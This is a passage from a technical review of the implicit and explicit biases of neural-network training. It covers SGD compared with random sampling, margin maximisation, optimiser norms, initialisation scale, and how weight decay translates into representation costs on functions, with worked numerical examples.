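The comparison with SGD also had a flaw, which Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which is large for a network of this size. Large weights produce large outputs, so once the network fits the data, the loss is close to zero and training nearly stops. Peleg and Hein fitted 2,000 small convolutional networks to 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% on test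 images and random sampling 82.8%. With the usual starting weights, scaled to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%. Random sampling did not improve, because rescaling a layer of these ReLU networks changes the size of the output but not the predicted class.

With 16 examples, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) made less than a quarter as many errors as random sampling. Widening the network improved SGD further but had little effect on random sampling, which suggests that the benefit of width comes from the optimiser. Extra depth hurt both methods about equally, so that effect probably comes from the architecture.

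This seems to contradict the counting experiment, but the two used very different amounts of data. A function that is wrong on 20% of inputs has a 2.8% chance of fitting 16 random examples, and a chance of about 10^(−58) of fitting 600. As the data rule out more of the bad functions, the optimiser's preferences among the rest matter less. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* tested the range in between, with 30, 300 and 600 training images. Guess-and-check is impractical with that many, so the paper restricted every weight to −1 or 1 and used an algorithm from statistical physics. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time, and it is less likely to move to a combination of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The corrections needed to equalise its visits show how many weight settings produce each combination. Across three architectures with 76,000 to 152,000 weights,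 the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues saw the same trend with larger training sets, where the two methods matched more closely at 20,000 images than at 1,000.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extend the narrow-teacher theorem to a more realistic kind of random sampling, over deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. An exact copy of the teacher has zero volume when weights are continuous, so they measure the volume of weight settings close to a copy, which compute nearly the same function. For a teacher of width w and depth d inside a network of width W and depth D, the number of examples needed grows roughly as w·d·W·D. With w = 5, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, this product is 150,000, while the network has about nine million weights. The theorem also allows some wrong labels, but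 in one version the error bound is roughly W times the fraction of wrong labels, so at width 1,000 it is uninformative unless fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) tested its theoretical bound by using guess-and-check on networks without activation functions. The test losses of 1,000 random solutions at each of three depths agreed with the bound.

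### Networks that are logical formulas

In most networks, P(f) and the course of training are both too complicated to analyse in detail. Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, chose a case where they could analyse both. Their networks have two layers of discrete weights, and each network corresponds to exactly one logical formula in disjunctive normal form. Such a formula joins clauses with "or", and each clause joins inputs or negated inputs with "and", as in "(A and not B) or C".

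Mingard, Skalse and colleagues show how a network can compute a logical formula with one hidden neuron per clause. For the clause "A and not B", the neuron has weight 1 on A, −1 on B and 0 on everything else, and it switches on only if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches 1. The output neuron switches on if any hidden neuron does. "The first input is 1" needs one clause with one input, while parity of three inputs needs four clauses with three inputs each.

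Mingard, Seier and colleagues trained their networks on Boolean functions with a Monte Carlo algorithm, which uses random changes to the weights instead of gradients. Training was predictable, and the networks developed interpretable features. Networks can therefore learn useful features without gradient descent, so feature learning alone is not evidence that gradients add a bias. This result doesn't show whether gradient descent would build up the same clauses in the same order.

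### After the last training error

The best-understood bias of gradient descent appears after the training errors have gone. Take a classifier with two weights that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts the positive class if the result is above zero. It has two training points, (2, 0) in the positive class and (0, −1) in the negative class, and any two positive weights classify both correctly. The usual logistic loss for a point is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the output with its sign reversed for points in the negative class. The total is

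ln(1 + e^(−2w₁)) + ln(1 + e^(−w₂)).

This sum never reaches zero, so both weights keep growing. With very small steps, w₁ grows at the rate 2/(1 + e^(2w₁)) and w₂ at the rate 1/(1 + e^(w₂)). Both weights start at zero, where the rates are 1 and 1/2, so they first move in the direction (2, 1). The first point's loss soon becomes tiny, which slows the growth of w₁, and w₂ overtakes it. After a long time t, w₁ is about ½ ln(4t) and w₂ is about ln t, so the direction approaches (1, 2).

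The margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point. It is 0.45 when the weight vector points in the direction (2, 1). In the direction (1, 2), both points lie 0.89 from the boundary, which is the largest possible margin. Maximizing the margin is equivalent to minimizing the L2 norm of the weights while keeping m ≥ 1 on both points. The smallest such weight vector is (1/2, 1), which also points in the direction (1, 2).

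The new input (2, −1.5) shows how gradient descent differs from random sampling. If we draw weights from a Gaussian distribution and keep only those that fit both training points, 59% of the resulting classifiers classify this input as positive. Gradient descent from zero also classifies it as positive at first, but switches at about t = 20, long after it has classified both training points correctly, and never switches back. The direction of the weights converges very slowly. The ratio w₂/w₁ should approach 2, but it is 1.67 at t = 1,000 and only 1.82 at t = 1,000,000.

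Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that when a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the direction with the largest margin. Lyu and Li extended the result to homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks without bias terms, where multiplying all weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Once the training loss is small enough, a suitably normalised margin keeps rising, and any direction the weights converge to is a stationary point of the margin-maximisation problem. In a deep network, that point need not have the largest possible margin, so the guarantee is weaker than in the linear case. The result fits the experiments of Peleg and Hein, who attribute SGD's advantage over random sampling to its higher margins.

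### Adam and Muon favour other norms

Plain gradient descent favours a small L2 norm because its step reduces the loss fastest for a given L2 length. Other optimisers use different measures of step length. Gunasekar and colleagues proved in 2018 that, on separable data, steepest descent under a given norm converges to the largest margin measured by that norm.

Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Without the averaging, every weight would move by the same amount in each step, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. The matching norm is the largest absolute weight. In the two-point example, both weights would then grow equally, in the direction (1, 1), and the input (2, −1.5) would stay positive. Under this norm, (1, 1) and (1/2, 1) are equally small, so there is more than one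 optimum, and which one training reaches depends on the path it takes. Adam also adds a small constant to the divisor, only to avoid dividing by zero. Once the gradients are much smaller than this constant, Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum, so its eventual preference can depend on the constant's value.

Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. Muon sets all the singular values of an update to roughly 1, so a direction whose gradient is a hundred times weaker than the strongest gets a step of about the same size. The matching norm is the spectral norm, the largest singular value. A matrix's other singular values can grow to that size without increasing the norm, so a preference for a small spectral norm does not in itself favour low-rank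 matrices, which have few non-zero singular values.

The practical effect of this varies. In the digit experiments of Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, Adam and Adagrad found similar functions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta. The two pairs differed noticeably, but the difference was small compared with the optimizers' overall agreement with random sampling.

### The scale of the starting weights

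Even with plain gradient descent, the starting weights can determine which norm ends up small. In the introduction's three-weight model, with training inputs (1, 4, 0) and (1, 0, 4), the weights that fit the data with the smallest L2 norm are (4, 8, 8), and those with the smallest L1 norm are (0, 9, 9). We can replace each weight w with u² − v² and start every u and v at the same value α, so that all three weights start at zero. The resulting model, called a diagonal linear network, can compute exactly the same functions as the original.

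The gradient of the loss with respect to u is now proportional to u, and the same holds for v, so changes compound like interest. Solving the equations for very small steps on the squared loss gives these end points:

| Starting value α | Final weights | Output for the new input (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (4.00, 8.00, 8.00) | 4.00 |
| 1 | (2.57, 8.36, 8.36) | 2.57 |
| 0.1 | (0.30, 8.93, 8.93) | 0.30 |
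| 0.01 | (0.03, 8.99, 8.99) | 0.03 |

For α = 0.01, u² starts at 0.0001 and has to grow about 90,000-fold for the second weight to reach 9. The first input is smaller in the training data, so its weight receives half as much total push as the second weight. Because growth compounds, half the push gives the square root of the growth factor, so the first weight grows only 300-fold, to 0.03. For α = 10, u² starts at 100 and needs to grow by only a few per cent. Compounding hardly matters for such small growth, so half the push gives about half the weight.

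Woodworth and colleagues proved in 2020 that this happens in general for diagonal linear networks. Large starting values lead to the solution with the smallest L2 norm, and very small ones lead to the solution with the smallest L1 norm. Every row of the table uses the same architecture, data, loss and algorithm, so a claim that gradient descent prefers simple functions is incomplete unless it gives the starting scale.

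### A norm that grows without limit

Perhaps some other norm would account for every case. Razin and Cohen ruled this out for matrix factorisation in 2020 with a very small example. A network multiplies two or more matrices together, and the product has to match three known entries of a 2 by 2 table:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | unknown | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

Let x be the unknown entry. With x = 0 both singular values are 1. With x = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.099, so the matrix is much larger but close to rank one. All common norms are smallest at x = 0, and every norm grows without limit as x does. A learner that minimised a norm would therefore keep x finite.

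The determinant, which is the top-left entry times the bottom-right minus the product of the other two, is −1 for every exact solution. But if the starting matrices have matching sizes in a certain sense, gradient descent with very small steps cannot change the sign of their product's determinant. Suppose the determinant starts positive, as it does for half of all starting points if each sign is equally likely. When every known entry is within 0.01 of its target, the two entries near 1 have a product of at least 0.98, and the entry near 0 is at most 0.01 in size. A positive determinant then requires x to be at least 98 in size. As the loss approaches zero, the size of x and every norm of the matrix go to infinity, while the matrix approaches rank one.

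This example refutes the idea that gradient descent always selects the solution with the smallest value of some fixed norm. It does not contradict the margin theorems. The weights grow forever there too, but the loss has no minimum at finite weights, and only the direction of the weights matters. Here the loss is the squared error, and gradient descent moves away from exact solutions of modest size. Low rank describes the outcome better than low norm does, and *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) lists further results in which gradient descent on linear networks leads to low rank. But the example is tiny and does not show that gradient descent always favors low rank.

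### Simple parts first

Gradient descent also learns the parts of a function in a certain order. To define the order for functions of bits, write each bit as 1 or −1. The majority function of three bits returns the value that at least two of them share, and it equals

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

Every function of bits has exactly one such expansion, called its Fourier-Walsh expansion. The degree of a term is the number of bits it multiplies, so majority has three terms of degree 1 and one of degree 3. The frequency of a term is how often it changes sign between neighbouring inputs, which here means inputs that differ in one bit. Flipping any of the three bits changes the sign of x₁x₂x₃, but only flipping the first changes the sign of x₁, so for bits the frequency equals the degree. For continuous inputs the terms are waves, and frequency is the number of cycles per unit of distance.

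In many networks, errors in low-frequency terms shrink faster than errors in high-frequency terms, a pattern known as spectral bias. If one error shrinks exponentially at rate 1 and another at rate 0.01, then after five units of time 0.7% of the first remains and 95% of the second. The low-frequency terms are enough to compute the majority of three bits, since the sign of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ gives the right answer. Parity of three bits is the single term x₁x₂x₃, so there is no simpler part to learn first.

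In *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022) tested for a bias towards low degree by hiding part of the input space. One of their example functions returns x₂x₃ if x₁ = 1 and x₃x₄ if x₁ = −1. Suppose all training examples have x₂ = 1. Then x₂x₃ and x₃ are equal, and a learner that prefers low degree will use x₃. When x₂ is free to vary, this learner is wrong whenever x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, which is a quarter of all inputs. The solution whose coefficients have the smallest L2 norm splits the weight equally between x₃ and x₂x₃, and does the same for the other terms. It outputs zero whenever x₂ = −1, and its squared error over all inputs is half that of the low-degree learner.

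Abbe and colleagues found that both fully connected networks and transformers (the architecture behind language models) came close to the low-degree prediction in experiments, though a proof exists only for linear models. They add that the original rule may have a shorter description than the low-degree one, because it computes the parity of two neighbouring bits in both cases, whereas the low-degree rule computes a parity in one case and copies a bit in the other. A learner that favoured short descriptions could therefore have done better than either type of network.

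Nakkiran and colleagues observed a similar order in classifiers in 2019. According to Paren's summary in *Sometimes less is more* (2026), SGD first learns something close to a linear classifier, then adds more complex structure, and still retains the linear part when training ends.

### When the easiest feature wins

If several features predict the label, learning the simplest one first can stop a network from learning the others. The logistic loss scales each point's contribution to the gradient by 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the point's margin (the label, ±1, times the network's output). This factor falls from 0.5 at m = 0 to 0.0067 at m = 5, about 75 times smaller. Once an easy feature has brought most points to m = 5, they contribute little gradient for learning a harder one.

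Shah and colleagues drew attention to this drawback in 2020. They defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces its decision boundary needs. As Paren recounts, their networks could rely on the simplest feature alone, even when a more complex feature predicted the label better and ignoring it hurt generalisation. Training several networks and combining their outputs helped little. The networks most biased towards simplicity had the same problem in Teney and colleagues' experiment with coloured bands next to digits.

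Paren measures the effect with features of adjustable difficulty and reliability. Each feature is a string of d bits, and the label is the parity of a secret half of the bits. Longer strings are harder to learn, and flipping some of the labels makes a feature less reliable. A three-layer fully connected network and a small transformer could each learn a perfectly reliable 16-bit feature from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings. Both could have memorised the examples instead, so their biases favoured the right rule here, even though it was a parity.

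Paren then combined one perfectly reliable feature with five short ones that each agreed with the label only 60% of the time. The training set again had 8,000 examples, and training was ten times as long. Both networks fitted the data almost perfectly, yet they struggled to use the reliable feature once it had 10 or more bits. The limit rose to 14 bits only when the weak features had two bits each. The weak features also added 10 to 30 bits to the input, so some of the difficulty may come from the larger search rather than from the shortcuts.

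More data can remove the problem. In a test with two features, one was fixed at 8 bits and 85% reliability, and the other varied from 6 to 12 bits. Both networks used the better feature in every case once they had at least 80,000 examples. When they differed, the transformer did better with unreliable labels, and the fully connected network did better with long strings. But the transformer also had about 35 times as many weights, a different learning rate and some explicit regularisation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

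One of Paren's results is hard to reconcile with the first claim. The transformer had 10,000 training steps to learn a noise-free 18-bit feature. It reached 75.7% accuracy on new inputs with 8,000 examples, but only 50.1% with 80,000, which is no better than guessing, and it had not fitted the training data. Given 100,000 steps, it learned the same 80,000 examples and generalised perfectly. If a learner samples functions from P(f) until one fits the data, extra noise-free examples only rule out more wrong functions. The transformer did worse with more examples because they slowed its training, and P(f) does not describe how long training takes.

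## What a penalty on weight size does to the learned function

Weight decay adds an explicit bias to any that gradient descent already has. In the introduction's three-weight model, a penalty on squared weights spreads the weight over all three inputs. In a network with hidden neurons, the same penalty tends to concentrate the function in a few neurons, because many settings of the weights compute the same function and only the setting with the smallest penalty matters.

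### The cheapest way to compute a function

Training with a penalty means minimising

loss(θ) + λ C(θ),

where θ stands for all the weights, C(θ) measures their size and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss depends only on the function that the weights compute. If two settings compute the same function, the one with the smaller C therefore has the lower total. This lets us minimise in two steps. For each function f, we first find the smallest C among all the settings that compute it. This minimum is the representation cost of f, written R(f). Then we look for the function that minimises

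loss(f) + λ R(f).

In this sense, every penalty on weights is also a penalty on functions. If λ is very small, the function that minimizes the penalized loss is close to the one with the lowest representation cost among those that fit the training data exactly. Training may stop at a different function, so the representation cost tells us which functions the penalty favors but not always which one a trained network computes.

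*Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) works out this translation for many kinds of model and extends it to functions that no finite ReLU network computes exactly. Finite ReLU networks compute only functions made of straight pieces, but they can approximate a smooth curve as closely as we like. The curve's representation cost is the lowest value that the costs of closer and closer approximations can approach. If those costs grow without limit however we choose the approximations, the curve's cost is infinite.

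Here, C is the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of layers of weights. A network with one hidden layer has two layers of weights, one leading into the hidden neurons and one leading out of them.

### Why squares turn into absolute values

A ReLU neuron with one input computes v·max(0, wx − b), where w is the input weight, v the output weight and b the bias. Multiplying w and b by 4 and dividing v by 4 leaves the function unchanged, and any other positive factor works as well. A pair of weights with product 4 has a sum of squares of 17 if the weights are 4 and 1, but only 8 if both are 2. In general,

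v² + w² = (|v| − |w|)² + 2|v||w|,

so the sum is lowest when the two weights have the same size, and it then equals 2|v||w|. Halving this gives a cost of |v||w| per neuron, and the cost of the whole network is the sum of |v||w| over its neurons. The calculation leaves the biases out of the penalty.

The L2 penalty on individual weights acts as an L1 penalty across neurons, because it in effect sums the absolute values of the neurons' products. Shrinking a neuron's product from 0.01 to 0 lowers the penalty by 0.01. If the penalty summed the squares of the products, it would fall by only 0.0001, and removing weak neurons altogether would gain little. A penalty on squares would also favor dividing a neuron's contribution among several neurons. Splitting a neuron with product 4 into two neurons with product 2 would lower the sum of squares from 16 to 8, but it leaves the sum of absolute values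 at 4.

Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, give the general form of this argument. Under weight decay, the incoming and outgoing weights of every ReLU neuron have equal L2 norms at the best solution, whatever the architecture. With several inputs and outputs, the penalty on a neuron is the product of these two norms. Statisticians call this kind of penalty the group lasso because it sets whole groups of weights to zero together, in this case all the weights of a neuron. A stronger penalty removes more neurons. A version of the result appeared in 1998 but became well known only after researchers rediscovered it in 2015.

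### The total change of slope

With a single input variable, we can read the cost directly off the graph of the function. The output of one neuron is flat on one side of the point x = b/w and has slope vw on the other. So the neuron puts a kink in the graph at that point and changes the slope there by |v||w|, which is exactly its cost. Two neurons with kinks at the same point may partly cancel, but the cheapest network avoids this waste. The cost of a function is therefore the total amount by which its slope changes, counting increases and decreases alike:

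R(f) = ∫ |f″(x)| dx.

At a kink, the integral increases by the size of the jump in slope. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, credit this 2019 result to Savarese and colleagues. It assumes that the network can add a straight line of any slope to its output without a penalty. A graph that bends gradually from slope 0 to slope 2 has a penalty of 2, the same as a graph with one sharp kink between those slopes. A zigzag with ten kinks between slopes 1 and −1 has a penalty of 20, however small its teeth are.

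Suppose the training data are the four points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The average slope is 0 between the first two points and 2 between the last two, so every function that fits must change its slope by at least 2 in total. Many functions manage with exactly 2. Three of them are zero up to x = 1 and have slope 2 after x = 2, and differ only in between:

| Between x = 1 and x = 2 | Output at x = 1.5 | Cost without biases | Cost with biases |
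|---|---|---|---|
| One kink at 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 3.606 |
| Smooth curve (x − 1)² | 0.25 | 2 | 3.620 |
| Kinks at 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.650 |

If the penalty leaves out the biases, it is the same for all of these functions, even though one needs a single hidden neuron, another needs two, and the smooth curve needs infinitely many. Parhi and Nowak explain that there is always a solution that minimizes the training objective with fewer neurons than data points. But a network that reaches this minimum may still have many more kinks than necessary, so the L1 effect alone does not guarantee sparsity in neurons.

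### Including the biases in the penalty

Some versions of weight decay shrink the biases too. The bias then counts as one more incoming weight, so the cost of a neuron is |v|√(w² + b²). Its kink is at x = b/w, which makes this equal to |v||w|√(1 + x²). Each change of slope now costs more the further it lies from zero:

R(f) = ∫ √(1 + x²) |f″(x)| dx.

Boursier and Flammarion proved this formula, which gives the last column of the table. The penalty is 2√(1 + 1.5²) = 3.606 for the single kink and √2 + √5 = 3.650 for the pair. All three functions in the table change slope by 2 in total, at an average position of 1.5. Because √(1 + x²) curves upwards, spreading the change to both sides of 1.5 adds more to the penalty on the right than it removes on the left.

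They also proved that, for any data with one input variable, exactly one function fits with the smallest penalty. This function has the fewest kinks of all functions that fit, provided that the line joining the data points in order doesn't keep bending in the same direction through six or more points in a row. The paper gives a counterexample where this condition fails. Points on a parabola can violate it. For classification into two classes with one input variable, the function with the largest margin has the fewest kinks without any such condition.

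However, this preference can be very weak. In the four-point example, the penalty for the two-kink function is only 1.2% larger than for the single kink. Adding 10 to every input doesn't change the shape of the data, but it reduces the difference in penalty from 0.045 to 0.0002. How strongly the penalty favours fewer kinks therefore depends on where the inputs lie relative to zero.

Boursier and Flammarion also trained networks with 200 hidden neurons on a small data set with one input. When the penalty included the bias terms, the learned function had two kinks, the fewest that the data allowed. When the penalty left them out, the kinks of the individual neurons were scattered, and the function was nearly smooth in one place and had an extra kink in another. When the starting weights were small, both versions learned functions with few kinks. Boursier and Flammarion attribute this to the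 implicit bias of gradient descent, which treats bias terms like any other weights. They write that it is still unclear whether fewer kinks lead to better predictions.

### Several inputs

With two inputs, a neuron creases the graph along a straight line that runs across the whole plane. With d inputs, the crease is a flat surface of dimension d − 1, called a hyperplane. The cost of a neuron is the size of its output weight times the L2 norm of its input weights. Ongie, Willett and colleagues expressed the resulting cost of a function without reference to any network in 2019. Again with an unpenalised linear part and free biases, it is

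R(f) = ‖K ℛ Δf‖.

Here Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of f along the coordinate axes. The Radon transform ℛ adds up Δf over each hyperplane, as a CT scanner adds up the density of tissue along each line through the body. K is the sharpening filter that CT software uses to reconstruct an image, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute values of the result. With one input, the formula reduces to the total change of slope.

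A function is cheap under this formula if it bends along few hyperplanes or bends only slightly. But some functions bend along lines that stop. An example is the pyramid

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|),

which has height 1 at the origin and is zero outside a square. Its edges are finite, while every crease that a single hidden layer can make continues forever. Cancelling the unwanted part of a crease takes further neurons, which bring unwanted creases of their own. No network with one hidden layer computes the pyramid on the whole plane, and its cost is infinite.

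A network with two hidden layers can represent the pyramid with a small sum of squared weights. Four neurons in the first layer compute max(0, x₁), max(0, −x₁), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂), which add up to |x₁| + |x₂|. One neuron in the second layer subtracts this sum from 1 and sets negative results to zero. All nine weights are 1 or −1, so their squares add up to 9, and rescaling the layers lowers this to about 7.6. Ongie and Parhi use the pyramid to prove a depth separation, meaning that some functions have a finite penalty with two hidden layers but an infinite one with a single hidden layer.

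### Wide networks with few distinct neurons

The cost formulas describe the best solution under a penalty. In *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) ask whether training also finds solutions with few neurons. They study a network with one hidden layer of infinite width, trained by SGD with weight decay on all weights and biases and a little random noise added at every step. Earlier work had shown that such training converges to a single distribution of neurons, whatever the starting weights. They examine this distribution as the noise goes to zero.

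In the limit, the input weights and biases of all the neurons line up along a finite number of directions. Neurons that share a direction compute the same function up to a constant factor, so one neuron can replace them all. Liang and colleagues call this an effective width collapse. The number of directions is at most 2P − 1, where P is the number of ways a hyperplane can split the training inputs into two groups (one group may be empty). Four points on a line allow four splits, so at most 7 directions remain. In a demonstration with two inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons, the neurons lined up in a small number of directions during training.

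The bound is weak. For 100 training points in general position in a plane, it allows 9,901 directions, and it grows much faster when the inputs have more dimensions. A second theorem shows that no two directions divide the training points in the same way. Liang and colleagues point out that the bound is not enough to guarantee generalisation, because it increases with the number of training points. Their proof also limits how steep the learned function can be, and they consider this limit a better basis for a guarantee. The collapse occurs at any strength of weight decay above zero, but the strength affects how steep the function is.

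A function with few neurons can also be a strange choice for the data. Suppose the only training points are (−10, 2) and (10, 2), and the network has no unpenalised linear or constant term. The constant function f(x) = 2 fits perfectly, but its penalty is at least 2, because a neuron's output at x = 0, v·max(0, −b), can't be larger than the neuron's penalty, |v|√(w² + b²). Two neurons with kinks at −0.1 and 0.1, the first rising to the right and the second to the left, also fit both points. Each has a penalty of only 2/√101, for a total of about 0.4. Their graph is a V with a flat bottom at a height of about 0.04. Bends near zero need only a small penalty because the input of 10 multiplies the neuron's weight, while a constant has to come entirely from penalised biases.

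For these two points, the results of Liang and colleagues allow bends only at −0.1 and 0.1. Shevchenko and colleagues had already proved in 2022 that the learned function must bend somewhere between the points. An unpenalised output bias would remove the problem, since the constant would then add nothing to the penalty. But the example shows that small choices about what to penalise can decide which function has the smallest penalty.

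### Depth and rank in linear networks

Depth doesn't change which functions a network without activation functions can represent. A linear network with L layers multiplies its input by L matrices in turn, which is the same as multiplying it by a single matrix, their product. But depth does change how large a weight penalty that single matrix incurs.

If the matrices are single numbers, the argument is the same as for the two weights of a neuron. To produce a number s > 0 as a product of L weights, it is cheapest to make every weight equal to s^(1/L). The average of the squared weights is then s^(2/L). For matrices, the same holds for each singular value σ separately, so the cost is

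R(f) = Σ σ^(2/L).

When L = 2, the cost is the sum of the singular values. For larger L, it is a power of a Schatten quasi-norm. As L grows, σ^(2/L) approaches 1 for every non-zero singular value σ, so the cost approaches the rank of the matrix. The table compares a rank-one matrix with singular values 5 and 0 to a rank-two matrix with singular values 2 and 2.

| Layers | Cost of (5, 0) | Cost of (2, 2) |
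|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.92 | 3.17 |
| 4 | 2.24 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 2.30 |

The penalty is lower for the rank-two matrix in networks with one or two layers, and lower for the rank-one matrix in networks with three or more. A network of any depth can represent both matrices, so the change comes entirely from the penalty.

Gradient descent can produce low rank without a penalty, but this effect differs from that of weight decay and can oppose it. Calling both a bias towards low rank hides this difference. In Razin and Cohen's 2 by 2 matrix with one unknown entry x, the two singular values of every exact solution multiply to 1. If one is s, the penalty at depth L is s^(2/L) + s^(−2/L), which is lowest at s = 1, where x = 0. Weight decay therefore favours x = 0 at every depth, while gradient descent without a penalty can send x to infinity and the matrix towards rank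 one.

### Functions of few input directions

*ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers* (Parkinson, Ongie and Willett, 2025) extends this analysis to networks with several linear layers before a single layer of ReLU neurons. As before, the linear layers don't change which functions the network can represent. The relevant property here is the number of input directions along which the function changes, which the paper calls the index rank. For example, max(0, x₁ + x₂) depends on two inputs but changes along only one direction, because inputs with the same sum give the same output.

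Let r be the index rank of f, and R₂(f) the cost in an ordinary network with one hidden layer. With L layers of weights in total, the cost satisfies

R_L(f) ≤ r^((L−2)/L) · R₂(f)^(2/L).

As L increases, the exponent of r approaches 1, the exponent of R₂(f) approaches 0, and the cost approaches r. In a shallow network, the penalty mostly favours functions that bend little. Each added linear layer shifts the emphasis towards functions that vary in only a few directions.

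In deep networks, the penalty can favor a function that varies along too few directions. Parkinson and colleagues took 32 training points from the function max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂), which varies along two directions and has R₂ = 2. They then searched for the function of a single direction that fits the same points with the smallest R₂. This function has to zigzag sharply, and its R₂ is about 287.5. The bound above is exact for r = 1, so with L layers the zigzag's penalty is 287.5^(2/L). The true function's penalty is 2 at every depth, because its two neurons use perpendicular directions and each contributes 1. The zigzag's penalty is 3.5 with nine layers, 2.03 with sixteen and 1.95 with seventeen. From seventeen layers on, the penalty is therefore lower for the zigzag than for the function that generated the data.

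Parkinson and colleagues mostly trained networks with between three and nine layers. None of the trained networks used too few directions, and those that got the number wrong used a few too many. With a little noise in the labels and a well-chosen depth, the number was almost always right. The extra linear layers improved generalisation when the true function depended on few directions and the amount of data was moderate. They recommend tuning the number of linear layers like any other setting.

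### Deep ReLU networks

The theory is less complete when every layer has ReLU neurons. Arthur Jacot has shown that the penalty in very deep networks lies between two kinds of rank, at least for functions made of linear pieces. The lower limit is the largest number of independent directions in which the output can move when the input changes slightly. The upper limit is the smallest number of intermediate values through which the computation can pass. The penalty is about 10 for a network that takes in ten numbers and returns them unchanged, and at most about 2 for one that calculates all ten outputs from two intermediate values.

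Both limits are 1 for any non-constant function with a single output, because the output itself can serve as the only intermediate value. The representation costs of all such functions therefore approach 1 as depth increases, however complicated the functions are. The few-direction result of Parkinson and colleagues does not apply here because it requires a single layer of ReLU neurons. Jacot's theorem may explain why deep networks with many outputs learn compact internal representations, but it cannot explain a preference for one yes-or-no classifier over another. Any such preference must come from the representation costs at finite depth, and there is no formula for those like the total change of slope.

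For networks of finite depth, Ongie and Parhi show that adding a layer never removes a function from the set of functions with finite cost. Going from one hidden layer to two adds functions such as the pyramid, but nobody knows whether every further layer adds more. They also show that N² neurons per hidden layer are always enough to reach the lowest possible total of loss and penalty on N training points.

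Their main result is that, for networks with two or more hidden layers and at least two inputs and two outputs, the cost does not behave like a norm. Consider the functions that map (x₁, x₂) to (max(0, x₁), 0) and to (0, max(0, x₂)). At any depth, a single chain of neurons with all weights equal to 1 computes either function, with a cost of 1. If the cost were a norm, the average of the two functions would have a cost of at most 1. But by an inequality of Ongie and Parhi, its cost is at least 2·(1/2)^(2/L), where L is the number of layers of weights. This bound is 1.26 for three layers and 1.41 for four. Averaging two functions can therefore produce one with a higher cost than either, just as averaging two matrices can produce one with a higher rank.

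Ongie and Parhi see this as mathematical support for the suspicion that no norm can explain the inductive bias of deep networks. The support is partial, because they leave open whether some true norm always stays within a constant factor of their measure. Their result also concerns explicit penalties, so it does not account for Razin and Cohen's example.

### Cheap functions and short programs

A low representation cost is a different kind of simplicity from having a short program. For example, a one-line program can return 1 for odd whole numbers and 0 for even ones. To do the same on the inputs from 0 to 1,024, a network with one hidden layer must produce a graph that rises and falls between neighbouring inputs, with slopes of 1 and −1 in turn. The slope changes by 2 at each of the 1,023 inputs between 0 and 1,024, so the cost is 2,046 and the squared weights add up to at least 4,092. A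 straight line has a cost of zero. Parity of many bits is similar. It depends only on the sum of the bits, and so on a single direction in the input space, yet Parkinson and colleagues cite a proof by Ardeshir and colleagues that the cost for one hidden layer is poorly suited to learning it.

Depth reduces the cost of this kind of repetition. Divide the input by 1,024 to get a number y between 0 and 1, and apply the folding step

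y → 2·max(0, y) − 4·max(0, y − 1/2).

The tent map stretches the lower half of the interval to full length and folds the upper half back over it. Each further application doubles the number of teeth in the graph, and after ten the output is 1 for odd inputs and 0 for even ones. A network with ten hidden layers of two neurons each can compute this function with squared weights that sum to about 380. Doubling the range of inputs adds one layer and increases the sum by 40, whereas in a network with one hidden layer it doubles the sum. A deep network can therefore compute the function with a much smaller sum of squared weights by repeating a step, as a program would, although each repetition needs its own layer and weights.

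Conversely, a function with a small penalty may still need a long program. For example, a function could start as a flat line at 0, with a coin toss at each whole number from 1 to 1,023 deciding whether its slope increases by 0.001 or stays the same. If the penalty leaves out the biases, this function has a penalty of about 0.5 in a network with one hidden layer, and never more than 1.023. But every toss can be worked out from the function's outputs at the whole numbers, so a program that computes it exactly will almost certainly need about 1,000 bits. The odd-even function has a one-line program, yet its penalty is more than a thousand times as large.

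The coin-toss function has a short approximate description because its graph stays fairly close to the parabola 0.00025x². At the far end, where the parabola reaches 262, the typical gap between the two is about 10. The odd-even function can't be approximated this well by a function with one hidden layer and small weights. The horizontal line at 1/2, for example, is wrong by 1/2 at every input.

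## What weight decay does in actual training

Weight decay favours functions with a low representation cost, but it may instead help real networks by changing the size of the weights during training, and so how much each gradient step alters the network. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR10 experiment, weight decay raised test accuracy by only 0.28 percentage points, too little to tell the two explanations apart. Grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data, gives a clearer test.

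### Fitting first, generalising later

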